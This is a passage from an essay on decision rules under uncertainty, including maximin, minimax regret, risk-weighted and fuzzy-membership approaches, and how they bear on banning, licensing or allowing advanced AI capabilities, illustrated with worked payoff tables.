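- Knowledge of the probabilities is impossible, or at best extremely insecure.
- The person choosing cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Rawls thought these features worked best in combination, and his paradigm case has all of them to the highest degree. His condition on probabilities is met if knowledge of them is extremely insecure, as it is for someone who can say only that p is between 1% and 60%. The wide bounds that a careful advocate of a ban would claim therefore satisfy it. Rawls adds that scepticism about probabilities is especially reasonable when a decision is fundamental and the chooser has to justify it to other people, as legislators do.

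Gardiner built his precautionary principle on these conditions. He argues that if they hold and the threat is realistic, people should take precautions against the worst case. Sunstein retells Gardiner's illustration, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, which seems right if nobody knows the odds. If the chance of the bullet were known to be one in ten million, A might be the better choice.

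The example is persuasive partly because the extra $50 matters so little compared with a bullet. If the $100 were instead a cure for the chooser's dying child, maximin would still pick B, but many parents would not.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. For climate change, he argued that the climate was too complex for reliable probabilities, that the damage might be catastrophic, and that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts that anyone should care so little about that cost, since much higher energy prices would bring unemployment and poverty. He also says that the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date, as does Jon Elster's use of maximin against nuclear power. Banning modified crops on this reasoning might have denied very poor people cheap nutrition. A judgement that a new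 technology meets the conditions can therefore look wrong later, and AI is changing faster than modified crops or nuclear power did.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the idea that one rule can capture precaution. It likens handling danger to navigating, where different cautious practices suit different stages, from first facing a dilemma to resolving it. MIRI's proposed off switch is a precaution of this kind. Governments could build it before choosing between a ban and a licence, so it has no row in the payoff table.

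### Does AI have unknown odds and intolerable outcomes?

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for disregarding forecasts of extinction, he argues that the path of AI development is uncertain and that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, so governments should regulate now instead of waiting for precise estimates of the risk.

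However, he is arguing for safety regulation. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, which he calls a small step in the right direction. In terms of the payoff table, he is comparing Licence with Allow. If Ban is also an option, the rule he recommends picks Ban, so an advocate of prohibition can fairly ask why he stopped at regulation. Part of the answer may be that he isn't relying on maximin alone. He grants that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it impeded were likely to outweigh AI's harms. Maximin doesn't allow that exception, because it depends on weighing benefits by their likelihood.

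Tokson also thinks experts can roughly estimate the chance of extinction. They can do this by multiplying the chance that people develop superhumanly capable AI, the chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and the chance that such an AI would drive humanity extinct. Each part has some precedent. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, one AI trained to sort data deleted it instead, and other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

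If these estimates are good enough to act on, maximin is redundant. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, although the 2023 survey question that Kauk reused had a median of 5%. At 10%, Licence has the highest expected value on the original payoffs, and it is roughly the policy Tokson favours. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, Ban has the highest expected value. Both results come from the argument from likelihood.

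His method may still leave the odds very insecure. If each of the three chances could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, their product, p, could be anywhere from 0.8% to 51%. Allow, Licence and Ban are each best for some values of p in that range. An advocate of maximin could accept Tokson's precedents and still say that AI meets Rawls's condition about probabilities.

The people in Rawls's thought experiment know even less than this. They cannot list the possible circumstances, let alone say how likely each one is, so Rawls claims only "a relation" between their reasoning and maximin. Carpenter and colleagues think AI analysts are in much the same position. They propose "dark speculation", which means systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios so that analysts can assign probabilities to them. Analysts would also need such a list of scenarios to apply maximin.

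Few people would dispute that extinction is intolerable. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that every government should in principle be able to accept a prohibition on superintelligence, because no state has an interest in an uncontrollable technology that could wipe out humanity. He adds that humanity would get only one chance to avoid this. But the condition that the worst case be intolerable applies to every option that maximin rejects, including the licence. If the worst outcome under a licence were a serious but contained disaster, people might be able to accept it. Rawls's conditions would then support ruling out free permission, but they would not support a ban.

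### How much a ban gives up

The condition that people care little for further gains is the hardest for a ban to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Phillips-Robins mentions cures for humanity's worst diseases.

How much AI's scientific and medical results support Sunstein depends on which systems the ban covers. A ban on superintelligence alone leaves existing AI in use, so its discoveries belong to the guaranteed minimum. Each new discovery then slightly strengthens the case that people have enough without superintelligence. A ban as broad as the Sanders–Casar bill's might mean giving up those same discoveries. Opponents of the narrower ban will reply that successes so far make larger ones likely from more capable AI. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it is weaker evidence than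 existing results.

"Enough" also means different things to different people. A healthy and prosperous person might care little for anything superintelligence could add, but someone with a fatal disease that no permitted system can cure would care a great deal. Rawls's minimum was a society with equal basic liberties and a decent position for its least fortunate members. A ban on superintelligence doesn't guarantee that minimum, since it leaves sick and destitute people as they are. Sunstein's objection is therefore hard to answer for superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can still argue that extinction is far worse than any missed cure, but they are then weighing losses against gains and have given up the claim that the gains matter little.

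A ban on a narrow capability with little legitimate use could meet the condition more easily. Take AI that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Suppose its benefit in the harmless state is only 2 under free permission and 1.2 under a licence, while the catastrophic payoffs stay at −1000 and −400:

| Option | Harmless state | Catastrophic state |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2 | −1000 |
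| Licence | 1.2 | −400 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Maximin still picks Ban. The expected-value rule now picks it too at any p above about 0.3%, so the two rules disagree only if the danger is very unlikely. An advocate of this ban could therefore accept a low estimate of p and still defend it under either rule.

The difficulty is defining the capability narrowly enough. Knowledge of what makes a pathogen dangerous may also help a laboratory design a vaccine, and Phillips-Robins points out that research into novel pathogens could either help stop the next pandemic or cause it. If a developer cannot remove the dangerous ability without removing the medical one, the benefit is no longer 2. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on AI that deceives humans has a similar problem, because a system that can play poker or write a convincing villain has some of the forbidden ability. Before using Rawls's conditions to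 defend a narrow ban, a legislator should find out what else the ban would remove.

### Harsanyi and the charge of pessimism

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational whatever the subject. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst in Chicago is death, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi attributes this to a lack of continuity. A reasonable person's choices should respond as the probability of a disaster shrinks toward zero, but under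 maximin they stay the same.

In another example, about justice, Harsanyi describes a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. If society must always favour its worst-off member, as Rawls's theory seems to require, the drug goes to the cancer patient. Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to give it to the other patient, who would recover. This example bears less directly on AI, because the feared catastrophe would kill everyone, so no group is favoured over another.

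The Chicago example does not refute Rawls, because it fails to meet two of his conditions. Airlines have accident statistics, and the excellent job matters a great deal to the New Yorker. A case from Phillips-Robins has the same limitation. A regulator is considering a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin would keep the drug off the market, which is plainly wrong, but the regulator knows the probability and so has no reason to use maximin.

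Harsanyi would not accept that reply, because he denies that anyone can do without probabilities. He thinks people who follow maximin are acting as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, whatever they say about their beliefs. A variation on the payoff table helps illustrate this. In the next table, the benefit of allowing the capability is higher, the licence's share of it is still 60%, and the catastrophic payoffs are unchanged.

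| Benefit of allowing, harmless state | Ban has the highest expected value if p is above | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | Ban |
| 1,000 | 60% | Ban |
| 10,000 | 94% | Ban |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | Ban |

Voting for a ban at the original payoffs is consistent with quite a modest p. Someone who would vote for it in every row of the table is behaving as Harsanyi describes. Advocates of a ban can use the table to check whether they are following maximin. If they would change their vote at any row, they care about the size of the benefit and are not following maximin.

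Rawls recognised a version of this problem, using an example in which one option yields either 0 or n and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always picks the second option, which looks sensible when n is 2. But when n is 1,000,000, that choice secures a millionth of a unit and gives up the chance of a million. Rawls agreed that this would be irrational at some point, but argued that such extreme choices could not arise in designing a just society, partly because equal liberties and an open economy would keep inequalities within limits. Nothing comparable limits how large the benefits of AI might be. Supporters of a ban can instead answer that the gap between the worst outcomes is enormous when one of them is extinction, though this doesn't work for smaller harms.

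### Infinite aversion to risk

Economists often express this objection by saying that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. A person with ordinary caution will accept a slightly worse worst case if the chance of a gain and the gain itself are large enough, but someone who follows maximin never will. In Sunstein's example, a person following maximin would turn down an option with a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. They would instead choose an option with a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible.

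Sunstein thinks the charge of infinite risk aversion is mistaken when nobody knows the probabilities. A critic can't judge how averse to risk someone is without knowing what risk they are refusing. A person who turns down an unknown gamble may be only moderately cautious. The critic can reply with Friedman's argument that the person's choice reveals a probability, but Sunstein rejects that argument.

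He concedes that a version of the objection works under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin would still require them to eliminate the risk, whatever they had to give up. This concession matters for AI because anyone who calls superintelligence a realistic threat is already committed to some bounds on its probability. If a legislator trusted the superforecasters' range of about 0–1%, Allow would have the highest expected value throughout that range on the original payoffs, but maximin would still pick Ban. With a range of 0–70%, the objection is much weaker, because Ban would have the highest expected value over most of the range. How pessimistic maximin looks therefore depends on the upper bound.

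Sunstein also raises the problem of pessimism with an example in which the odds of catastrophe are unknown. A society faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic, and as many that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Eliminating any one hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it could spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are almost sure to happen. Banning one kind of AI on worst-case grounds may be affordable, but a legislator who accepts that argument for a ban should expect to hear it again about synthetic biology, climate engineering and later technologies.

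### Cheap bans and costly bans

Even where the conditions hold, maximin may add little. Sunstein observes that a society should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown danger of catastrophe, and that it needs no special rule to reach that conclusion. He calls this the objection that the argument is trivial. Real disputes over regulation nearly always concern costly precautions, where people do care about what they would give up. Defenders of maximin could drop the condition about small gains and apply the rule to costly precautions too, but Sunstein finds it far from obvious that they should.

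Sunstein gives the example of a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. Nobody knows the odds, and maximin supports a ban. If those were the only two outcomes, the ban would have the higher expected value only if the loss were more than 99.5% likely. Sunstein suggests that a society that could easily absorb a $10 million loss might reject maximin here, and perhaps even use maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

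He proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what a society would lose by avoiding it. Answering these questions doesn't require probabilities, but it does require payoffs whose sizes are meaningful. In the original payoff table, moving from Allow to Licence gives up 40 in the harmless state and prevents a loss of 600 in the catastrophic one. Moving from Licence to Ban gives up another 60 and prevents a further loss of only 400. The first move provides 15 units of protection for each unit of benefit given up, and the second provides fewer than 7. This rough comparison therefore supports a licence more strongly than it supports replacing the licence with a ban, and someone who wants the ban has to explain why the extra protection still justifies giving up the extra benefit.

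In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost–benefit analysis would also justify eliminating the worst case, because it is either fairly probable or sufficiently bad. Another involves "fat tails", distributions in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Only the last involves unknown probabilities. He also warns that new technologies may offer "miracles", remote or uncertain chances of extraordinary benefit that mirror the worst cases.

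Sunstein is more favorable to precaution in his 2024 article. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI in this conclusion. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions. Scher and colleagues give a reason to think waiting would be imprudent. Once someone has trained an AI that can cause catastrophic harm, governments have to control both its use and the training of others like it, so Scher and colleagues want development to stop before that point. But strong protective measures need not amount to a ban, and Sunstein does not recommend one.

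Sunstein draws some support from experiments in which people chose rules for distributing goods. Most preferred maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum to either maximising the average alone or giving priority to the worst-off. A legislator could treat catastrophes similarly by excluding every option whose worst outcome is below some floor and then choosing among the rest on other grounds. In the payoff table, a floor of −500 excludes only Allow, and a floor of −100 excludes Licence as well. The dispute is then about where to set the floor, which voters can discuss without any decision theory.

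### What complete ignorance implies

So far the case for maximin has come from intuitions about examples. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz tried to derive a rule from what it means to know nothing. They define complete ignorance as having no prior information that sets any state apart from the others. They also do not assume a fixed list of states, so how someone divides up the possibilities should make no difference.

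*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) restates their result with four axioms:

- Preferences are consistent, so that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- An option that does at least as well in every state is at least as good, and one that does better in every state is better.
- Swapping payoffs between states changes nothing, since no state is special.
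- If two options each give the same payoff in one state as in another, merging those two states changes nothing.

It follows from these that only an option's best and worst outcomes count. For example, with three states, technology X might yield −1000, −1000 and 100, while technology Y yields −1000, 100 and 100, so X is catastrophic in two states and Y in only one. We can rearrange X's payoffs as 100, −1000 and −1000. Neither technology's payoff now differs between the last two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves X with 100 and −1000 and Y with −1000 and 100. These differ only in order, so X and Y are equally good. A third technology that yields −1000, 0 and 100 is at least as good as X and at most as good as Y, so it is equally good too. The same holds for any middle payoff between −1000 and 100.

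The theorem gives worst-case reasoning some support, because it shows that someone in complete ignorance who accepts the axioms has to focus on the best and worst outcomes. But it does not require them to focus on the worst alone. Hurwicz's own rule divides the weight between the two, and maximin is the special case in which the worst outcome gets all of it. If a is the weight on the worst outcome, the scores in the original payoff table equal the expected values with a in place of p, so Ban wins when a is above about 13%.

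Supporting a ban does not require complete pessimism. Someone who gives the best and worst cases equal weight will favor a ban by a wide margin. An optimist who sets a, the weight on the worst case, at 5% will choose Allow, and the theorem does not show that the optimist is wrong.

The axioms also conflict with the principle that nobody should choose a weakly dominated option. Y does better than X in one state and no worse in the others, yet the theorem ranks them as equally good. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that strengthening the second axiom to include this principle produces a contradiction. Complete ignorance is also a demanding assumption. If any evidence makes the catastrophic state more or less credible than the harmless one, the swapping axiom has no justification. People who cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of danger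 are no longer completely ignorant in this sense.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two attitudes that can support worst-case reasoning. People who are averse to ambiguity decide pessimistically because they lack precise probabilities, as if the unknown odds were unfavourable. People who avoid risk give more weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds exactly. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who defend precaution.

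Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the mathematics. For an option with two possible outcomes, where q is the chance of the better one, its value is

worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², better outcomes count for less. In her example, law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of one worth 10, with failure worth 0 in both. Music school has a slightly higher expected value, at 1 against 0.99. With q², law school has the higher value, at 0.98 against 0.1.

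In the payoff table, q is 1 − p, and squaring it roughly halves the break-even probabilities. Licence becomes better than Allow at about 3.2% instead of 6.25%, and Ban becomes better than Licence at about 6.7% instead of 13%. At p = 10%, where the expected-value rule favoured Licence, the values become −109 for Allow, −27.4 for Licence and 0 for Ban. A risk-avoidant legislator who accepts the 10% figure therefore has a reason to ban that does not depend on ignorance or on maximin.

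Benefits still count on this approach. At the same 10%, Licence would beat Ban again if its value in the harmless state were above about 94 instead of 60. Only an extreme attitude, with r(q) = 0 for every q below 1, reproduces maximin. Buchak thinks that caution can be unreasonable, as when someone with a 98% chance of succeeding as a musician goes to law school instead. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, Bognar (2011) also finds a less absolute basis for precaution in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

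Legislators take risks with other people's lives. Buchak argues that when we don't know how other people feel about risk, we should presume that they would give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. She adds that attitudes to risk make the most difference in gambles that nobody can repeat, and building superintelligence may well be one. Her argument fits climate change better than AI. In her simple climate model, future people suffer the disaster and present people make the sacrifices to prevent it. A lasting ban on AI would protect future people but also deprive them of its benefits, including cures for diseases that would otherwise kill them. Nobody knows exactly how much caution is reasonable either, and q² is only an illustration.

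Supporters of a ban can tell which attitude they hold by asking whether they would still want it if they learned that p was exactly 10%. If they were troubled only by not knowing p, they would have no reason left for special caution, and on the original payoffs they should accept a licence instead. If they would still want the ban, they are giving extra weight to catastrophe itself, and they need at least a rough estimate of p to show that this weight is enough to justify the ban.

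## Applying minimax regret: comparing the cost of each mistake

Unlike maximin, minimax regret depends on how much good a capability would do. The regret for each payoff in the original table is the best payoff in its column minus that payoff.

| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Licence | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

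A ban has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret supports a ban here, as maximin did. Manski warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. They agree here because the regret is 100 for a needless ban and 1000 for wrongly giving free permission.

Suppose that Allow and Ban are the only options and that nobody knows anything about p. Banning a harmless capability brings a regret of B, the lost benefit, and allowing a catastrophic one brings a regret of L, the catastrophic loss, so minimax regret selects a ban exactly when L is greater than B. Treating the two states as equally likely leads to the same choice, because Allow's expected value at p = 50% is (B − L)/2. But splitting the harmless state into variants, which overturned the ban under the principle of insufficient reason, would not change either option's largest regret, because regret does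 not depend on how many states people list.

The next table uses the same four sizes of benefit, for which maximin always chose Ban, and the same assumptions about the licence and the catastrophe.

| Benefit of allowing, harmless state | Allow's largest regret | Licence's largest regret | Ban's largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | Ban |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | Licence |
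| 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | Allow |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | Allow |

Under minimax regret, Licence ranks above Ban once the benefit passes 400, and Allow ranks above Licence once it passes 2,500. The second row assumes a licence that reduces the size of the harm. If inspectors instead either stop the catastrophe or miss it altogether, Licence's largest regret is at least 1,000, no better than Allow's.

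Minimax regret is more sensible than maximin in this respect, but it requires more information. A legislator using maximin only has to rank the outcomes from worst to best, while one using minimax regret also has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another. For superintelligence, that means comparing human extinction with missed cures and lost wealth. Most people would consider extinction far worse, which is enough to justify a ban under minimax regret if we know nothing about the probabilities. An opponent can reply that the missed benefits might be enormous too, or that we do know something about the probabilities.

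### The midpoint of a range

Manski worked out what minimax regret implies for a choice between two options when the probability lies within known bounds. In his 2018 example, retold in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski 2026), a doctor can either observe a patient or treat them aggressively. The treatment has the same result whether or not the patient is ill, like an operation that always removes a tumour and has the same side effects. Observation is better than treatment for a healthy patient and worse for a sick one. A ban resembles the treatment because it yields 0 in both states.

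Allow and Ban break even when p is about 9.1%. If p is higher than that, allowing is the mistake, and its regret is 1100p − 100. If p is lower, banning is the mistake, and its regret is 100 − 1100p. Both regrets grow at the same rate as p moves away from the break-even point. Allow's largest regret therefore occurs at the top of the range and Ban's at the bottom, and the choice depends on which end is further from 9.1%. This gives the midpoint rule:

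ban if (lowest p + highest p) / 2 is above the break-even probability.

| Range for p | Midpoint | Allow's largest regret | Ban's largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10% (expert medians for 2100, in 2026) | 6% | 10 | 78 | Allow |
| 0.25–12% (AI experts in 2022, middle half) | 6.1% | 32 | 97 | Allow |
| 1–30% | 15.5% | 230 | 89 | Ban |
| 0–70% (AI researchers in 2023, middle 90%) | 35% | 670 | 100 | Ban |

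Complete ignorance is the special case of a range from 0 to 100%. Its midpoint is 50%, and the break-even probability is below 50% exactly when L is greater than B.

The choice depends mostly on the upper bound because the break-even point is so low. The lower bound can be at most 9.1 points below the break-even point, while the upper bound can be 90 points above it. Someone whose lower bound is zero should ban once the upper bound passes about 18%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the break-even point falls to about 1%, and even the 2–10% range leads to a ban. Both sides in a debate therefore have a motive to argue about the highest credible estimate and ignore the rest. If one forecaster persuades a committee to raise its upper bound from 10% to 30%, the choice changes from Allow to Ban, even if all the other forecasters stay near 2%.

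The midpoint rule covers only two options, and adding a licence requires a fuller calculation.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so the result depends on which other options are considered. Suppose a senator proposes a publicly funded programme to build the capability as fast as possible, with no safety rules. The programme would be worth 1400 in the harmless state and −2000 in the catastrophic one.

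| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1300 | 1000 | 1300 |
| Licence | 1340 | 400 | 1340 |
| Ban | 1400 | 0 | 1400 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 2000 | 2000 |

The programme has the largest maximum regret of the four options, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But its payoff of 1400 is now the best in the harmless state, which raises Ban's maximum regret from 100 to 1400. Allow's rises only from 1000 to 1300, so Allow becomes the choice. Ban would still be chosen over any one of the others if those two were the only options. Its maximum regret would be 100 compared with 1000 for Allow, 60 compared with 400 for Licence, and 1400 compared with 2000 for the programme.

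In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered minimax regret seriously defective because adding or removing an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the rest. People could also exploit this defect. An opponent of a ban could increase the ban's regret by proposing an amendment that no one supports. A supporter could increase the regret of not banning by proposing an option that does well only in the catastrophic state.

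Manski's *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* suggests one reply. Chernoff's requirement concerns consistency between choices from different lists, whereas Manski wants planners to make good decisions in the situation they are in. He points out that no theorem shows why anyone should find such requirements compelling. Their defenders have to appeal to introspection, which leads decision theorists to different conclusions. In his lectures on *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), he says that the theory built on these requirements offers "no description of substantively good decisions".

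Another reply is that a ban really does give up 1400, rather than 100, if the new option could have given the country 1400. But that option also risks a loss of 2000, and anyone who rejects the programme has already refused that risk.

Manski's reply is more convincing for a doctor choosing between two treatments than for a legislature, which writes its own list of options. His lectures suggest a partial remedy of listing only options that may actually be available. Advocates who rely on regret can also check whether their result holds when they remove each rejected option in turn. The original table passes this test, since Ban still wins when either Licence or Allow is removed.

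### Permitting a share of the use

A planner can sometimes divide a population between two policies instead of choosing one. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which infects everybody and kills anyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive.

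Manski then considers a familiar policy of known value and an innovation whose value lies somewhere between a worst and a best case. Minimax regret gives the innovation to this share of the population:

(best value of the innovation − value of the familiar policy) / (best value of the innovation − worst value of the innovation).

Suppose Ban is the familiar policy, worth 0, and Allow is worth between −1000 and 100. If the government permits a share f of use, and benefit and harm both grow in proportion to f, the regret is 100(1 − f) in the harmless state and 1000f in the catastrophic one. Minimax regret selects the share that makes these equal, f = 100/1100, or 1/11, while maximin would still permit no use. At 1/11, the regret is about 91 in both states, which is better than the ban's maximum of 100. A smaller share would raise the regret in the harmless state, and a larger share would raise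 it in the catastrophic one. The share also equals the break-even probability of catastrophe, 9.1%.

When harm is proportional to use and nobody can tell whether the innovation is better, minimax regret always permits some use, so it cannot justify a total ban. For AI that gives medical advice, a regulator might let one hospital in eleven use it, and most of any harm would fall on those hospitals' patients.

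Manski's formula gives equal weight to wrongly adopting an innovation and wrongly rejecting it. He sees no intrinsic reason to favour the status quo, although regulators commonly do so by placing the burden of proof on innovations. The Future of Life Institute's statement places that burden on developers, so its supporters would need a separate argument for weighting the two mistakes differently.

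The calculation changes if harm spreads beyond the permitted users. Manski's example is carbon emissions. Governments could set different rules for different emitters, but emissions anywhere affect everyone's climate, since "we inhabit one Earth". Superintelligence may be a more extreme case. If a single system anywhere would kill everyone, permitting even a hundredth of the use causes the full loss of 1000. Every share above zero then has a maximum regret of at least 1000, compared with 100 for the ban, so the minimax-regret choice is a total ban.

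Many cases are in between. Suppose that in the catastrophic state the first use causes an immediate loss of F, and the rest of the 1000 builds up in proportion to further use. If F is 50, the formula becomes 50/1050, and the rule permits a share of just under 5%. If F is 100 or more, it permits nothing. The rule therefore requires a total ban only if the first use would immediately cause a loss at least as large as the entire benefit that the ban gives up.

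Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) states the exceptions more generally. When the best policy is unclear, minimax regret always leads to a partial allocation "absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations". The loss F is one such fixed cost. Deontological considerations are moral rules that do not depend on consequences, so someone who bans AI on those grounds does not need a payoff table.

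Superintelligence meets the threshold condition if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. AI that can design a pathogen might meet it too, because one release could start a pandemic. AI that helps with ordinary fraud almost certainly doesn't, since the damage grows with the number of fraudsters.

Partial permission also treats similar applicants differently. Manski replies that a lottery gives everybody the same chance beforehand, and that Americans have accepted this in random tax audits and the Vietnam draft. He also argues that a lottery produces evidence. In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school, but knows only that the average under a new preparatory programme would be between 0 and 4 years. It starts by enrolling 32.5% of pupils. As results arrive, the bounds narrow and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A regulator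 could expand access to an AI capability in the same way, if the early mistakes were small enough to recover from.

### Counting some states as less possible than others

Every state listed in a payoff table usually counts as fully possible, and every other state as impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026) instead give each state a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, a term from fuzzy set theory. Degrees of membership are not probabilities and need not add up to one, so the harmless and catastrophic states could both have a membership of 1. To apply minimax regret, the decision maker multiplies each regret by the membership of its state, then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

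If the harmless state in the original table has a membership of 1 and the catastrophic state has a membership of m, the largest weighted regret is 1000m for Allow, the larger of 40 and 400m for Licence, and 100 for Ban. Ban has the smallest maximum if m is above 0.25, Licence if m is between 0.04 and 0.25, and Allow if m is below 0.04. Weighting also removes most of the influence of far-fetched states. If free permission were still worth 100 in the earlier asteroid example, a membership of 0.01 would give Ban a weighted regret of only 11 there.

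Weighting can also keep an extreme estimate from determining the choice. Suppose a committee lists 1%, 10% and 30% as possible values for p, and its only options are Allow and Ban. If all three values have full membership, the largest regrets are 230 for Allow and 89 for Ban, so the committee should ban. If the 30% figure has a membership of only 0.3, Allow's regret there falls to 69, which is below Ban's 89, so the committee should allow.

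Dominitz and Manski propose three tests for a rule that uses these weights:

- It should never rank an option below one that it weakly dominates.
- Payoffs in a state with zero membership should make no difference.
- If the rule selects the option that would be best in some state, raising that state's membership should not make the rule abandon the option.

Weighted minimax regret passes all three, but weighted maximin can fail the second and third. For example, adding 2000 to every payoff gives Allow 2100 and 1000, and Ban 2000 in both states, which doesn't change how ordinary maximin ranks them. But if the table also includes an impossible state with a membership of 0, every weighted payoff in that state is 0. This is lower than any other payoff in the table, so all the options have the same worst outcome and weighted maximin ranks them equally.

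The third test produces a stranger result, in which taking the catastrophe more seriously removes the support for a ban. With the same payoffs, suppose the harmless state has a membership of 0.4 and the catastrophic state 0.3. Allow's worst weighted payoff is 300 and Ban's is 600, so the rule selects Ban. If the catastrophic state's membership rises to 1, the worst weighted payoffs become 840 for Allow and 800 for Ban, so the rule selects Allow. This reversal cannot occur with the negative payoffs in Dominitz and Manski's own example, but their conclusion is right for positive payoffs. Regrets avoid both problems because they are never negative and the best option in a state always has a regret of zero there.

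The meaning of a membership of 0.25 is less clear. Dominitz and Manski chose a neutral mathematical term because they found words such as "credibility" impossible to define, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find the idea useful. In weighted regret, a membership of 0.25 has the same effect as cutting the stakes in that state to a quarter. A legislator has no obvious way to show that the right figure is 0.3 rather than 0.2, although in the payoff table 0.3 leads to a ban and 0.2 to a licence. Still, the method can include a doubtful scenario while giving it less influence than a well-supported one, which an all-or-nothing test of realism cannot do.

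### The state nobody listed

Dominitz and Manski represent everything missing from the table with a single extra state, which has its own degree of membership. Nobody knows the payoffs in that state, but Dominitz and Manski assume that the decision maker can set limits on how much better or worse one option might be than another.

They use this to interpret a 2013 argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who described a regulator choosing between an option with well-understood consequences and one whose consequences depend heavily on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option. Grant and Quiggin see this as the case for the precautionary principle.

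A legislator who gives the catastrophic state a membership of only 0.04 prefers Allow to Ban, because the largest weighted regret is 40 for Allow and 100 for Ban. The legislator then adds an unlisted state in which Allow could turn out up to 2000 worse than Ban and could never turn out better. They switch to Ban once this state's membership passes 0.05, because 0.05 × 2000 equals Ban's regret of 100. The legislator then supports a ban even though they find none of the catastrophes that people have described very plausible.

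Weighted regret supports precaution more easily than a weighted sum of payoffs does. Regret depends on the largest amount by which Allow might be worse than Ban in the unlisted state. The weighted sum definitely favors Ban only if even the smallest possible difference, multiplied by the state's membership, outweighs Allow's advantage in the listed states. If the smallest difference is zero and the largest is 2000, the sum may not determine which option is better.

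This argument depends mainly on the assumption that surprises can only count against Allow. If an unforeseen benefit could make Allow up to 2000 better than Ban, both options would have the same weighted regret in the unlisted state, and there would be no reason to switch. Grant and Quiggin's argument is therefore strongest where people understand the safe option well. A permanent worldwide ban on a technology is also unfamiliar, so its supporters cannot just assume that it would bring no surprises.

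### The climate studies

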